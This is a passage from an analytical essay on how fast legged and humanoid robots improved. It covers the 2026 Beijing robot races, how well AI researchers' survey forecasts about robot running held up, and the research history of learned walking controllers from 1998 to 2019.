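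Sprinting conditions were easier still, since the robots only had to run straight along an indoor track. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that the robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes robots collapsing one by one after the final and crews carrying some away on stretchers. Part of the reason is that a robot running at 11.6 metres per second, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, needs more than 11 metres to stop however good its controller is. But Cassie had to stop and stay standing for its much slower record and the 2026 sprinters did not, so the two 100-metre times don't measure quite the same skill.

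### Does a fast time show competence?

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the half-marathon "just a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to the old races between horses and cars. A person who runs a half-marathon quickly probably has good balance and eyesight and can cope with surprises. Brooks argues that people wrongly assume the same of a robot. The course was mapped in advance, nobody was in the way, and the robot demonstrated no ability that would make it safe near people. Brooks said a robot running safely through a crowd "would be amazing."

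Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, is less critical. He accepts that following a known route without a pilot counts as autonomy for that task, and compares it to early self-driving cars that could only keep to a lane. The scientifically interesting test would be to have a robot cross a crowded market in a place it had never been, without hitting anyone. No robot in Beijing attempted that. Hurst sees the race as a turning point in worldwide interest in robotics, and thinks critics are asking too much too early: "It's like looking at the first cars and being like, 'It doesn't fly.'"

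Brooks and Hurst disagree less than their tone suggests. Brooks is talking about what the race implies for other tasks, and Fern largely concedes that point with the market example. Hurst is comparing the robots with earlier ones. By that comparison the race does matter, because running at 7 metres per second for most of an hour without falling or overheating takes durable motors and joints, which a working robot also needs. Brooks therefore goes too far in saying "It doesn't matter". Brooks and Hurst each have their own robotics company, and neither company sells racing robots.

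Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the sprint "a significant milestone" because balance, impacts and motor performance all get harder to manage at higher speeds. He said the fall at the barrier raised more useful questions about whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, and recover from a mistake and keep working.

### Rough ground, crowds and paid work

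The best evidence of walking on rough ground comes from four-legged robots. By 2022 ANYmal had hiked a mountain trail, and *Efficient and Versatile Quadrupedal Skating*, a 2026 paper on robots with skates, describes learned controllers for four-legged robots as matching or exceeding those that experts design. The Beijing road race adds little to this evidence because it tested cooling and navigation more than footing. Its course climbed 100 metres in total, with gradients of up to 8 percent and turns of nearly 90 degrees.

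RAIBO2 ran its marathon among people, and Choongin Lee, its lead researcher, told The Independent that the marathon showed the robot could do deliveries and patrols in cities "with many people and random objects". That reading is generous, because a person steered the robot throughout. *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* (Krywko, 2026) reports that it had a camera but no software to interpret the road. The lab describes a team of a controller, a camera operator and crowd support, working in stretches of 10 kilometres. The run is good evidence that the robot can trot beside people for hours without breaking down, but it doesn't show that the robot can avoid them on its own.

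Legged robots have progressed more slowly in paid work than in racing. Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid Digit to operate safely in a warehouse. Galaxea AI, a Chinese robot maker, has filled thousands of orders for robots that carry, place and pack things, according to its marketing director, but filled orders don't show how well the robots work. China's official newspaper, People's Daily, wrote during the Games that housekeeper and caregiver robots were "still in the pilot and validation phase". Jhoo (2026), in *4-legged Korean robot runs full marathon on single charge*, reports that RAIBO2's makers plan to mass-produce it for inspection, security and disaster work. Four-legged inspection robots such as Spot are further along.

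Sales figures are a poor guide to how good legged robots are, because buyers include universities and racing teams. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 85 percent of the world total. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments a year worldwide by 2030, about thirty times the 2025 total, but this assumes that customers will find uses for the robots.

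### Did speed jump off its trend?

There is hardly a trend in humanoid running speed to measure a jump against. Cassie averaged 4.0 metres per second in 2022. Unitree's H1 won the 400 metres at the 2025 Games in 88 seconds (Popa 2026, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*), or 4.5 metres per second. That is a gain of about 0.15 metres per second each year. A year later Tiangong Ultra ran the same distance at 10.5 metres per second. At the old rate, the extra 5.9 metres per second would have taken nearly 40 years, or a little over 20 assuming a steady percentage gain. Either figure is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

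I would not put much weight on this comparison, because it has only two data points and Cassie was not built for sprinting. The 2025 100 metres would be a better match for Cassie's, but Global Times gives the winning time only as "over 12 seconds", a pace that is hard to reconcile with the 400 metres result. The jump is also smaller if four-legged robots are included, since Boston Dynamics' WildCat had reportedly reached 8.5 metres per second before 2019.

 

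The August sprint times were also in line with what robots had done in April. The average speed in the human 400-metre record is about 1.5 times that in the human half-marathon record. Multiplying Lightning's half-marathon speed of 7.0 metres per second by 1.5 gives a 400-metre time of about 38 seconds, and the August winner took 38.15. The close match is partly luck, because robots and people slow down for different reasons. Still, the sprint records were not a second large improvement after the one between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

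Entries grew just as steeply. The half-marathon had about five times as many teams in 2026 as in 2025, and the Games went from 280 teams to 666 and from just over 500 robots to 2,056, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). More entrants improve the best time even if the typical robot stays the same, but this effect is too small to explain the 110-minute difference between the two winning times. If finishing times followed a bell curve, the fastest of 21 entrants would be about 1.9 standard deviations faster than average, and the fastest of 100 about 2.5. For that extra 0.6 to account for 110 minutes, the standard deviation would have to be about three hours, longer than the 2025 winner took to finish.

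Money is a more likely cause of the improvement, though harder to count. More than 140 Chinese companies made complete humanoids in 2025. The Beijing district that organises the half-marathon has policies to support such firms and houses over 300 companies in the wider field, so it also has a reason to want impressive results. Many 2026 teams entered the same few robots, from Unitree, Honor and the makers of Tiangong, according to Belt and Road Portal (2026), so one company's good design could improve the results of dozens of teams. Companies had also begun to build robots for racing, which hardly anyone had done before 2025. Honor, for example, lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games.

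The speed record is therefore best described as a trend that turned sharply upwards when well-funded companies started working on it. The series of records is too short to call the change a discontinuity.

The improvement also looked more sudden because people noticed some advances late. Hurst said that perhaps six people in robotics understood in 2021 what Cassie's run meant. RAIBO2 ran its marathon on 17 November 2024, according to KAIST RAILAB, the laboratory that built the robot. When the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, Krywko's article described the run as coming "hot on the heels" of the humanoid sprints, although it took place 21 months before them.

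### How steady progress can look like a leap

Reliability may have a different history from speed. Suppose every step carries the same chance p of a fall, whatever happened on the steps before. The chance of taking n steps without falling is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A half-marathon is about 21,000 one-metre steps.

| Chance of a fall per step | 100 m without a fall | 5 km without a fall | Half-marathon without a fall |
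|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.7% | less than one in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 61% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 95% | 81% |

A robot that falls once in 1,000 steps can usually finish a sprint without falling, but has almost no chance of doing so over 21 kilometres. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step course, falls became ten times rarer each year, but slower progress can produce a similar leap. If the chance of falling on each step halved every year, the share of half-marathons finished without a fall would rise from 5 to 50 percent in about two years. Longer strides also help. A robot that falls once in 10,000 steps would finish a half-marathon without falling 35 percent of the time with two-metre steps, compared with 12 percent with one-metre steps.

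The Beijing results show a less steep improvement. The share of teams that finished rose from 29 percent in 2025 to a little over 45 percent in 2026. By the same formula, the average number of race-ending failures per half-marathon fell from about 1.25 to 0.8, while the winning speed tripled. Even the improvement in the finishing rate is uncertain, because with 21 starters the 95 percent interval for the 2025 rate runs from 11 to 52 percent. Finishing is also a loose measure of staying upright, since a robot can fall, get help and still win.

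Counts of actual falls are scarcer. Cassie fell twice in 5 kilometres in 2021, and Lightning is known to have fallen once in 21 kilometres in 2026. Taken at face value, that is about eight times fewer falls per kilometre in just under five years, or a halving roughly every 19 months. These figures fit steady improvement, but they would fit sudden improvement nearly as well because they rest on only three falls. An overheated computer caused one of those falls, and another began with a barricade.

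To tell whether the improvement was sudden, someone would need a log of every robot that starts a race, including those that drop out. The log would record the distance covered, the time, place and cause of each fall, every rescue, and whether a person was steering. It would also have to include practice runs, or the count would favour teams whose robots fail in private. On a logarithmic plot covering several years, falls per kilometre would follow a straight line if progress had been steady and show a bend or a step if it hadn't. The times and places of falls would also test the assumption that every step is equally risky, which is probably wrong because motors heat up late in a race and sharp turns are harder than straights.

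One race could supply much of this. The next half-marathon is on 18 April 2027, according to Qianlong's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026). If the robots there covered a total of 1,000 kilometres and fell once every 10 kilometres, the organisers could count about 100 falls, enough to estimate the fall rate to within about 20 percent.

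## What did experts predict about walking and running robots, and were they right?

In May and June 2016, a year after the robots fell over in Pomona, machine-learning researchers estimated when a two-legged robot could beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres. Their middle estimates ran from 2026 to about 2031, depending on the wording of the question, and a robot ran fast enough in April 2026. They also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker well before robots could outrun people, but that didn't happen.

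### The question about a 5-kilometre race

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote the main report on the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each respondent received four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, so only 28 people answered the one about running, which required a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets".

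Respondents were estimating when this would be feasible, not when it would happen. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that a task is feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

The team also asked the question in two ways. Some respondents estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The table shows the median answers for the three tasks on the list that needed a robot body.

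| Task | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Combined estimate for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the 5 km race | 30%, 70%, 95% | 5, 10, 20 | 11.8 years |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5%, 85%, 99% | 5, 10, 15 | 8.4 years |
| Fold laundry at shop speed | 55%, 95%, 99% | 2, 5.5, 10 | 5.6 years |

The two versions should agree, because both measure the same belief, but for the race they don't. People who gave years thought the race would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible in ten years, in 2026, while people who gave chances put it at only 30 percent by then. Drawing a straight line between the second group's 30 percent at ten years and 70 percent at twenty gives a 50 percent chance at about fifteen years, in 2031.

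To get a single figure, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50 percent. For the race, that was 11.8 years away, in spring 2028.

### Has a robot met the standard?

Honor's Lightning ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50:26, which is 3,026 seconds for 21.1 kilometres. At the same average speed, 5 kilometres takes

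3,026 × 5 / 21.0975 ≈ 717 seconds, or 11:57

Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda ran 5,000 metres on a track in 12:35 in 2020, and Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran 5 kilometres on the road in 12:49 in 2021. At its average pace, Lightning would cover the same distance more than half a minute faster than either man, even though its time includes the crash into the barricade.

On the natural reading of the question, a robot has met the milestone. The robots had rehearsed the course and had it to themselves, but the question did not ask for an unfamiliar route, and human road races also take place on closed, measured streets. No champion raced Lightning over 5 kilometres, though a robot that can hold that pace for four times the distance would very probably have won. Someone who thinks "city streets" was meant to include kerbs, traffic and pedestrians would say the milestone has not been met, and nobody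 can now find out which reading the 28 respondents had in mind.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the date earlier, because it counts a task as feasible once one well-resourced lab could do it in less than a year. If Honor could do it by April 2026, the task was already feasible at some point in the spring of 2025, about when the best robot in Beijing needed 2 hours and 40 minutes for the half-marathon. Honor's demonstration gives only the latest possible date, and the task may have been feasible even earlier, because hardly any company was trying to build a racing robot before 2025.

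If we take 2025 as the date, the people who gave years predicted it about one year too late, the combined estimate was about three years too late, and the people who gave chances were about six years too late. None of these is a bad miss for a forecast made nine years ahead. The last group also gave a 30 percent chance of it happening by 2026, and events with a 30 percent chance happen often.

### Laundry and LEGO were supposed to come first

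The combined estimates gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee by the start of 2022. They gave robots the same chance, by the autumn of 2024, of building any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions without hardware specialized for the job. As far as is publicly known, no robot had done either to that standard by the summer of 2026, though some could fold laundry slowly.

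*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a blog post published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in February 2023, was the first attempt to grade the survey. It counts ten of the 32 tasks as publicly achieved, when the forecasts had implied about nine. It also gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts' score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

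The post concludes that progress had been faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics. The evidence on robotics is weaker than that suggests. All three robot tasks were unmet, but by the post's own method the experts had given the race and LEGO only a 10 percent chance each by that date, and laundry 50 percent. If those chances were right, all three tasks would still be unmet 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 40 percent of the time. The experts' Brier score on the three robot tasks was 0.09, better than their score on the whole list. In early 2023, the only evidence that robots were behind schedule was that laundry was about a year overdue.

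Ten years after the survey there is more to grade:

| Task | Chance by mid-2026, from people who gave chances | Chance by mid-2026, from people who gave years | Publicly achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 50% | yes |
| Laundry | 55% | 90% | no |
| LEGO | 57.5% | 50% | no |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.44 | |

Both groups did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time. But the test covered only three tasks, and deciding whether a task was "feasible" takes a lot of judgment. If a judge ruled that some rich lab could have got laundry folding up to shop speed within a year had it really tried, that ruling alone would lower the second group's score from 0.44, which is poor, to 0.17, which is good. The ruling would be hard to justify, though, since several well-funded companies have worked on folding laundry.

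The experts' error about the order of the tasks is better supported than the scores. Both groups of respondents expected a robot to do laundry well before one won the race, but a robot won the race first. The case is less clear for LEGO, because the respondents who gave years put both LEGO and the race at ten years, and their answers differed only at the 90 percent mark. The samples were also small, with 30 people answering on laundry and 35 on LEGO, and were mostly made up of different people.

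### Was the race forecast skill or a round number?

The respondents who gave years said 2026 for the race, which was very accurate, but their other answers make this less impressive. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent predicted an even chance of success in exactly ten years. The full answer for the race, 5, 10 and 20 years, was also the answer for five other tasks, including transcribing speech, writing a song good enough for the US Top 40 and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. These problems are very unlikely to have been equally difficult. Many people probably answered "ten years" for tasks that seemed hard but not out of reach, and if enough tasks get that answer, one or two of them will be achieved on time by chance.

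The sample was also small. If the 28 respondents split evenly, about 14 answered each version. With 14 answers, a 94 percent confidence interval for the median of all such researchers runs from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, a range that includes more than half the answers. The researchers had published in machine learning and were not selected for expertise in legged robots. Some may have worked with robots, but the published results do not report their answers separately.

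The effect of the wording also suggests that respondents lacked a worked-out view of the problem, since people who have one should give much the same answer however someone asks. AI Impacts found that respondents usually gave later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. The Rethink Priorities post checked ten of the tasks and found this gap in only five, no difference in three, and the opposite gap in two. Among the three robot tasks, the wording made a large difference for the race and laundry, and a small one in the opposite direction for LEGO.

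Averaging answers like these can still produce a useful estimate if people's mistakes are unrelated and cancel out, but not if everyone defaults to the same round number or has the same wrong idea of which tasks are easy.

### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and 738 researchers took part. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median dates from the two surveys. The date for an even chance of success had moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2027 for laundry, from 2026 to 2027 for LEGO, and from 2026 to 2032 for the race. Researchers in both 2016 and 2022 put the race ten years away.

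Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, a joke among forecasters that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. If people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date, the predicted date will move one year later every year. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half of what Platt's Law implies, while the date for the race moved the full six.

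A forecaster who had followed legged robots would have had some reason to move the date earlier, since Cassie had run its 5 kilometres outdoors in July 2021 and set its 100-metre record in May 2022, a few weeks before the second survey opened. But Cassie took 53 minutes to run the 5 kilometres, about four times as long as the best humans take, which was a reason to leave the date alone. Probably few respondents weighed either point. Alexander notes that they predicted 2027 for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also predicted that tasks ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed would take four to ten years.

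The 2022 panel predicted the race much less accurately than the 2016 panel, despite having six more years of evidence. A robot ran the necessary pace less than four years after the 2022 forecast. This is another reason to think the 2016 panel was partly lucky. If respondents in both years were saying "about ten years" out of habit, the 2016 panel was accurate only because a robot happened to reach that pace about ten years later.

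The third survey, in October 2023, was far larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of those with working addresses, and about 250 estimates for each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The list includes installing the wiring in a new house, at 17 years, but not the race, so respondents gave the race an even chance of happening before the end of 2033.

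The journal version of the same paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), has a more useful comparison. Among people who gave years, the estimate for the race was about 3.5 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 6.8 years. Estimates for only two of the 32 tasks moved earlier by more than that. Laundry moved 0.7 years earlier and LEGO 0.4 years later, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The researchers were becoming more hopeful about robots' legs but not their hands. This shift was in the right direction and came before the first Beijing half-marathon.

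This evidence is only suggestive. In 32 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two would pass by chance. Seven passed, so most of those changes are probably real, but the change for the race was among the weaker ones. The wider sample does not explain the shift, because the race forecasts of researchers from the two original conferences and from the four added in 2023 differed by only about a month.

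The forecast order of the tasks did not change either. A chart of the 2023 estimates, made two and a half years before a robot ran the race at record pace, still places laundry and LEGO before the race. Each question now had 250 answers, so chance alone should no longer produce a large error. The remaining explanation is that many researchers shared a mistaken belief about which robot skills were close.

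### What individuals said

People have said a lot about the future of walking robots, but few of their statements include a date and a checkable outcome. The best-known verdict on the 2015 finals, Popular Science's headline that they were a bust, can't be scored as a forecast because it described an event that had already happened. Anyone who took it to mean that two-legged robots would keep falling over for many years had reason to reconsider in February 2016, when the new Atlas walked through snow and got up after lying face down. The headline would have been right, though, as a prediction that such robots were a long way from useful work in a disaster.

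Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, published the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* in February 2018. Irpan argued that deep reinforcement learning needed enormous amounts of practice and often learned the wrong thing, and pointed out that Boston Dynamics got its results with classical control. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan said no, and estimated that this answer was right at least 70 percent of the time. The essay was a fair description of early 2018, but it quickly became outdated for legged robots. Minitaur galloped under a learned controller later that year, and ANYmal broke its own speed record with one in 2019.

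But Irpan's title includes the word "yet", and he never predicted when robots would walk. His essay also lists things that might help. Faster hardware would make the large amount of practice needed matter less, and training on more varied and difficult tasks can make learning easier. Both turned out to be important for walking, so the essay was more accurate than its title.

Rodney Brooks, who called the Beijing race a stunt, took the unusual step of publishing a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. The prediction closest to walking was about a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. He seems to have been right about the first date. Cassie climbed an outdoor staircase in 2021 and ANYmal hiked a mountain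 in 2022, but neither feat showed that a robot could find its way through any cluttered house. The other two dates are still in the future.

Predictions like "not before 2026" are easier to get right than they look. They fail only if the event happens before the named date, so a forecaster who names a very early date is almost certain to be correct but tells the reader very little. Brooks's dates were far enough away to carry some risk. They were about competence in homes, so they were not a guide to when a robot would win a race.

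Roadmaps have the opposite bias, because the researchers who write them want governments to pay for the research. *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, first published in 2009 by researchers from universities and industry, set goals for five, ten and fifteen years ahead. Within fifteen years, service robots on legs, tracks or wheels were to move at high speed through completely new and changing surroundings, without collisions, while handling objects. Robots were still far from meeting that goal in 2024. They came closest on legged movement. By 2020, ANYmal could cross ground it had never seen, though not at high speed or while handling objects.

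The boldest successful prediction, made in October 2025, was that robots would outrun Usain Bolt within a year. In August 2025, a Tiangong Ultra had won the 100 metres at the Games in Beijing in 21.50 seconds. In August 2026, about ten months after the prediction, one ran it in 9.39 seconds. But someone who had made the same prediction every October since 2016 would also have been right in 2025, after being wrong nine times. We would need to see the forecaster's other predictions to know whether they had seen something that others missed.

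The same problem affects any collection of quotations about robots. People remember the statements that later events made look foolish or clever, and forget the hundreds of others. The 2016 survey is better evidence, since Grace and colleagues fixed all 32 questions and published the answers before anyone knew the outcomes. The median respondent gave the race at least a 70 percent chance within twenty years, so experts did not think robot runners were many decades off. But the survey doesn't show that they understood why legs would improve so fast, and their answers on laundry suggest that they didn't.

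## Could a careful observer have seen the change coming?

Someone who read the papers on walking as they appeared could probably have forecast better than the survey respondents did. We can judge how much better by considering an observer in 1998, 2010, mid-2015 and early 2019 who knows only what researchers had published by then.

### 1998: an eight-legged robot and a crude simulation

In the 1990s some researchers trained robot controllers in simulation by artificial evolution. The computer scores a population of random controllers, makes new ones by mixing the settings of the best and changing a few at random, and repeats. Sceptics argued that this would not work for complicated robots, because an accurate simulation would run so slowly, or take so long to write, that it would save no time over evolving the controller on the robot itself.

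In 1998 Nick Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* described a way round this called a minimal simulation. The designer models only the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, and only roughly. Everything else in the simulation changes at random from trial to trial, so controllers that rely on it score badly. The modelled features also vary a little, which penalizes controllers that need them to be exact. This method is now called domain randomization. Jakobi also warned that with too much variation, no good controller would evolve, anticipating the timid policies that researchers got from too much randomization twenty years later.

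Jakobi's walking robot was about 30 centimetres long, with eight legs and two motors in each. The simulation computed no forces at all. It moved each side of the robot by

speed of one side = sum over its four legs of (backward sweep of the leg × how low the leg is)

where "how low" runs from 0 for a leg held high to 1 for a leg on the ground. If two legs sweep back by 0.1 at a lowness of 0.8, while the other two swing forward by 0.1 at a lowness of 0.2, the side advances by 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.12. The formula is wrong as physics, since a leg in the air pushes on nothing. But the fastest way to move under it is to press down the legs that push and lift the legs that swing, which is also how the real robot has to walk. The simulation was hopeless at predicting what happens when legs collide or the belly drags, and that didn't matter, because a controller that walks well never gets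 into those situations.

Good controllers evolved within about 3,500 generations. The run took 14 hours on one workstation and simulated more than 11 weeks of walking, about 130 times faster than real time. Jakobi reports that the physical robot then walked, turned away from obstacles and backed away when it bumped into something.

The evidence has gaps. Jakobi gave no measurements of the real robot's walking, because it had no sensors to record its leg movements. The simulation was also close enough that Jakobi did not need to vary it for this robot, so the experiment is evidence for training in simulation but not for randomization. Above all, an eight-legged robot can always keep several feet on the ground, so it hardly has to balance. Jakobi's shortcut works when success is much easier to model than failure, and Jakobi concedes that this may not hold for many robots. A two-legged robot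 is close to falling at every step, so its simulator must also model near-falls accurately.

An observer in 1998 could have said that controllers trained in simulation might one day run walking robots, and that randomly varying the simulation was a sensible way to allow for its errors. The observer would have had no basis for predicting when this would happen. Nobody had shown the approach on a robot that had to balance, and Jakobi's evolutionary method adjusted only 177 numbers, far fewer than a modern walking policy has.

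### 2010: a virtual walker that expects to be pushed

In 2010, Wang and colleagues filled in part of what was missing by training a simulated human to walk while random forces pushed it. They also randomized the user's steering commands, the starting pose and the noise in the muscles. The figure adapted its walking style to the conditions without anyone specifying how. On a slippery floor with noisy muscles it bent its knees and held out its arms, and on a narrow wall in gusty wind it took small steps.

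They also found that strong disturbances at the start trapped the search in poor solutions. So they trained first without disturbances, then continued from that result with weak pushes, and then with stronger ones. ANYmal's terrain curriculum followed the same principle ten years later.

An observer of physical robots had less reason for optimism. DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme supplied six teams with the same small four-legged robot so they could concentrate on software. Four teams had completed the challenge when it ended in 2009, but Ha and colleagues write that learning made up only a small part of the control software. Where robots did learn to walk, engineers had usually designed the controller by hand and left a few settings for the robot to tune.

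In 2010, a careful observer could justifiably have forecast only that if someone found a dependable way to train large networks, and if a simulator could represent a real robot well enough, then practising against random disturbances would probably make the robot hard to knock over. The observer could not have said when either condition would be met. They would also have needed to follow computer graphics research to know about the work of Wang and colleagues, who wanted to animate characters and presented their result at a graphics conference.

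### Mid-2015: running in simulation while the robots fell

In June 2015, the month of the finals in Pomona, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* met the condition about training. Its simulated two-legged walker learned a fast gait that the researchers called "effectively completely stable". The controller was a general neural network with more than 10,000 adjustable numbers that turned the body's state directly into joint torques. The reward was forward speed plus a small bonus for staying up, minus tiny penalties for effort and hard impacts. When rewarded for head height instead, the same walker learned to stand up from lying on its back.

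A few months later, Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov (2015) showed in *Ensemble-CIO* that a movement that worked in simulation could fail on a real robot. They used Darwin-OP, a humanoid weighing less than 3 kilograms. They measured it as carefully as they reasonably could, computed a walking movement on the resulting model and played it back on the robot, which fell. Feedback that corrected departures from the plan helped somewhat but not enough.

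Mordatch and colleagues then planned for ten models at once, with limb masses varied by 20 percent and slightly different centres of mass and contact points. The computer looked for a single sequence of target joint angles that worked on all ten. They report that, with this plan and feedback, the robot succeeded in 90 percent of attempts to walk forwards, 95 percent to walk sideways and 80 percent to turn. Each attempt was only a couple of steps, starting and ending at a standstill, and took the computer about five minutes to plan. Still, varying the model had now helped a robot that had to balance, which Jakobi's work with an eight-legged robot could not show.

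From mid-2015, an observer could reasonably have said that physical robots would, more likely than not, walk using learned controllers within ten years. Simulated walkers no longer needed a hand-designed controller, and their training could run on one machine. But no learned policy had yet kept a real robot on its feet, and until one did, a reader could reasonably doubt that the simulated results would carry over to physical robots.

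### Early 2019: two laboratories, two robots

Simulated bodies learned much more varied movement before that evidence arrived. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (July 2017), Heess, TB and colleagues trained a walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid on obstacle courses, with a new course for every trial. The reward was still mostly for forward speed, but the bodies learned to jump over gaps, crouch under platforms and steer around walls. The planar walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. Policies trained on hurdles also tended to do better on slopes, rubble and changed friction that were absent from their training, which suggested that varied terrain might be as useful as varied physics. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, published the same month, showed a simulated humanoid chasing moving targets and getting up off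 the ground while being hit by cubes.

These papers also contained warnings. Heess and colleagues found that their humanoid's behaviour varied widely between training runs with identical settings. All three bodies received exact measurements of the ground ahead, which no real robot has.

Meanwhile, researchers were making gradual progress in transferring walking policies from simulation to physical robots. *Combining Model-Based Policy Search with Online Model Learning* (Mordatch, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) paired a policy trained in simulation with a second controller that learned how the physical humanoid responded as it moved. In April 2018, Tan and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on the Minitaur robot with no further training. They pointed out that researchers had trained and tested most recent learned walkers only in simulation, so nobody knew whether they would work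 on hardware. Early in 2019, another laboratory also transferred policies without further training, this time to ANYmal, a robot with different motors.

At this point the observer had good reason to be confident. One laboratory's success might have depended on its particular robot or an unusually patient team, but a second success on a very different robot made that less likely. Rough ground was the obvious next step, because Heess and colleagues had already trained simulated walkers to cross it. The observer had not yet seen an outdoor test or a full-sized two-legged robot that had learned to run, and had no reason to expect that phone companies would soon be building racing robots.

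### Why the simulated walkers came first

A policy tested in the same simulation it trained in isn't affected by the sim-to-real gap. Its sensors can be perfect, its motors can respond instantly, and a fall takes only a fraction of a second of computing. Researchers who wanted to improve a learning algorithm therefore had little reason to buy a robot.

Small simulator errors also affect walking robots more than other machines. Tan and colleagues explain that a walking robot's contacts with the ground keep changing, so a tiny mistake in the model can lead to entirely different motion. Researchers had already trained some grasping robots on real hardware, but falls made that much harder with walking robots.

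The dates below are when each result was reported. The simulated robots never had the same bodies as the laboratory robots, so the gaps between dates are approximate.

| Ability | In simulation | On a physical robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a walker against random pushes | 2010 | 2018 (Minitaur) | 8 years |
| Running on four legs with a neural-network policy | June 2015 | April 2018 (Minitaur) | 3 years |
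| Getting up off the floor | June 2015 (two legs) | early 2019 (ANYmal, four legs) | 3½ years |
| Crossing rough terrain | July 2017 | 2020 (ANYmal) | 3 years |
| Running on two legs with a neural-network policy | June 2015 | July 2021 (Cassie, outdoors) | 6 years |

An observer in early 2019 could have seen gaps of about three years for four-legged running and for getting up. Adding three years to the 2017 obstacle courses gives 2020 for rough ground, and ANYmal did walk through mud and snow that year. For running on two legs, the same rule gives 2018, which was three years too early. The rule would also have looked wrong in 2013, because the 2010 work on random pushes had led to nothing comparable on a robot.

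### Were engineered robots getting there anyway?

Robots with hand-written controllers were improving throughout this period. The MIT Cheetah and WildCat ran much faster than the first learned walkers, and Ha and colleagues describe how motors and optimization kept improving as learning rose. They call engineered control and reinforcement learning the two dominant approaches and say both have been very successful on four-legged robots. Alan Fern likewise attributes the speed of the 2026 racers to engineering and investment. An observer who had never heard of reinforcement learning could have followed the engineered machines and concluded that robots would eventually run very fast.

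The trend in engineered controllers is much less useful for predicting progress on rough ground. An observer could not have told from it that ANYmal's learned controller would soon outperform the older one there, or work at every site without retuning. Boston Dynamics, with its long experience of engineered walking, would also have had little reason to add reinforcement learning to Spot's software if its existing methods were about to solve the same problems.

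The rival interpretation is therefore right about speed and mostly wrong about robustness. The general direction was also easier to forecast because better walking did not depend on learning alone.

### Would the same signs have raised false alarms?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to predict than it was. The papers of 1998, 2010 and 2015 seem to lead to ANYmal because anyone who assembles them today knows which papers to pick. One protection is to turn the pattern into a rule and check how often it would have misled people. A simple rule would be to expect a robot to have an ability within five years of a convincing demonstration in simulation.

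For legged robots alone, the rule would have failed several times before it worked. It was wrong after 1998, after 2010, and about a family of engineered methods, dating from 2012 onwards, that plan a robot's contacts and movements in a single calculation. Ha and colleagues write that these methods were impressive in simulation but still had limited use on real robots in 2024.

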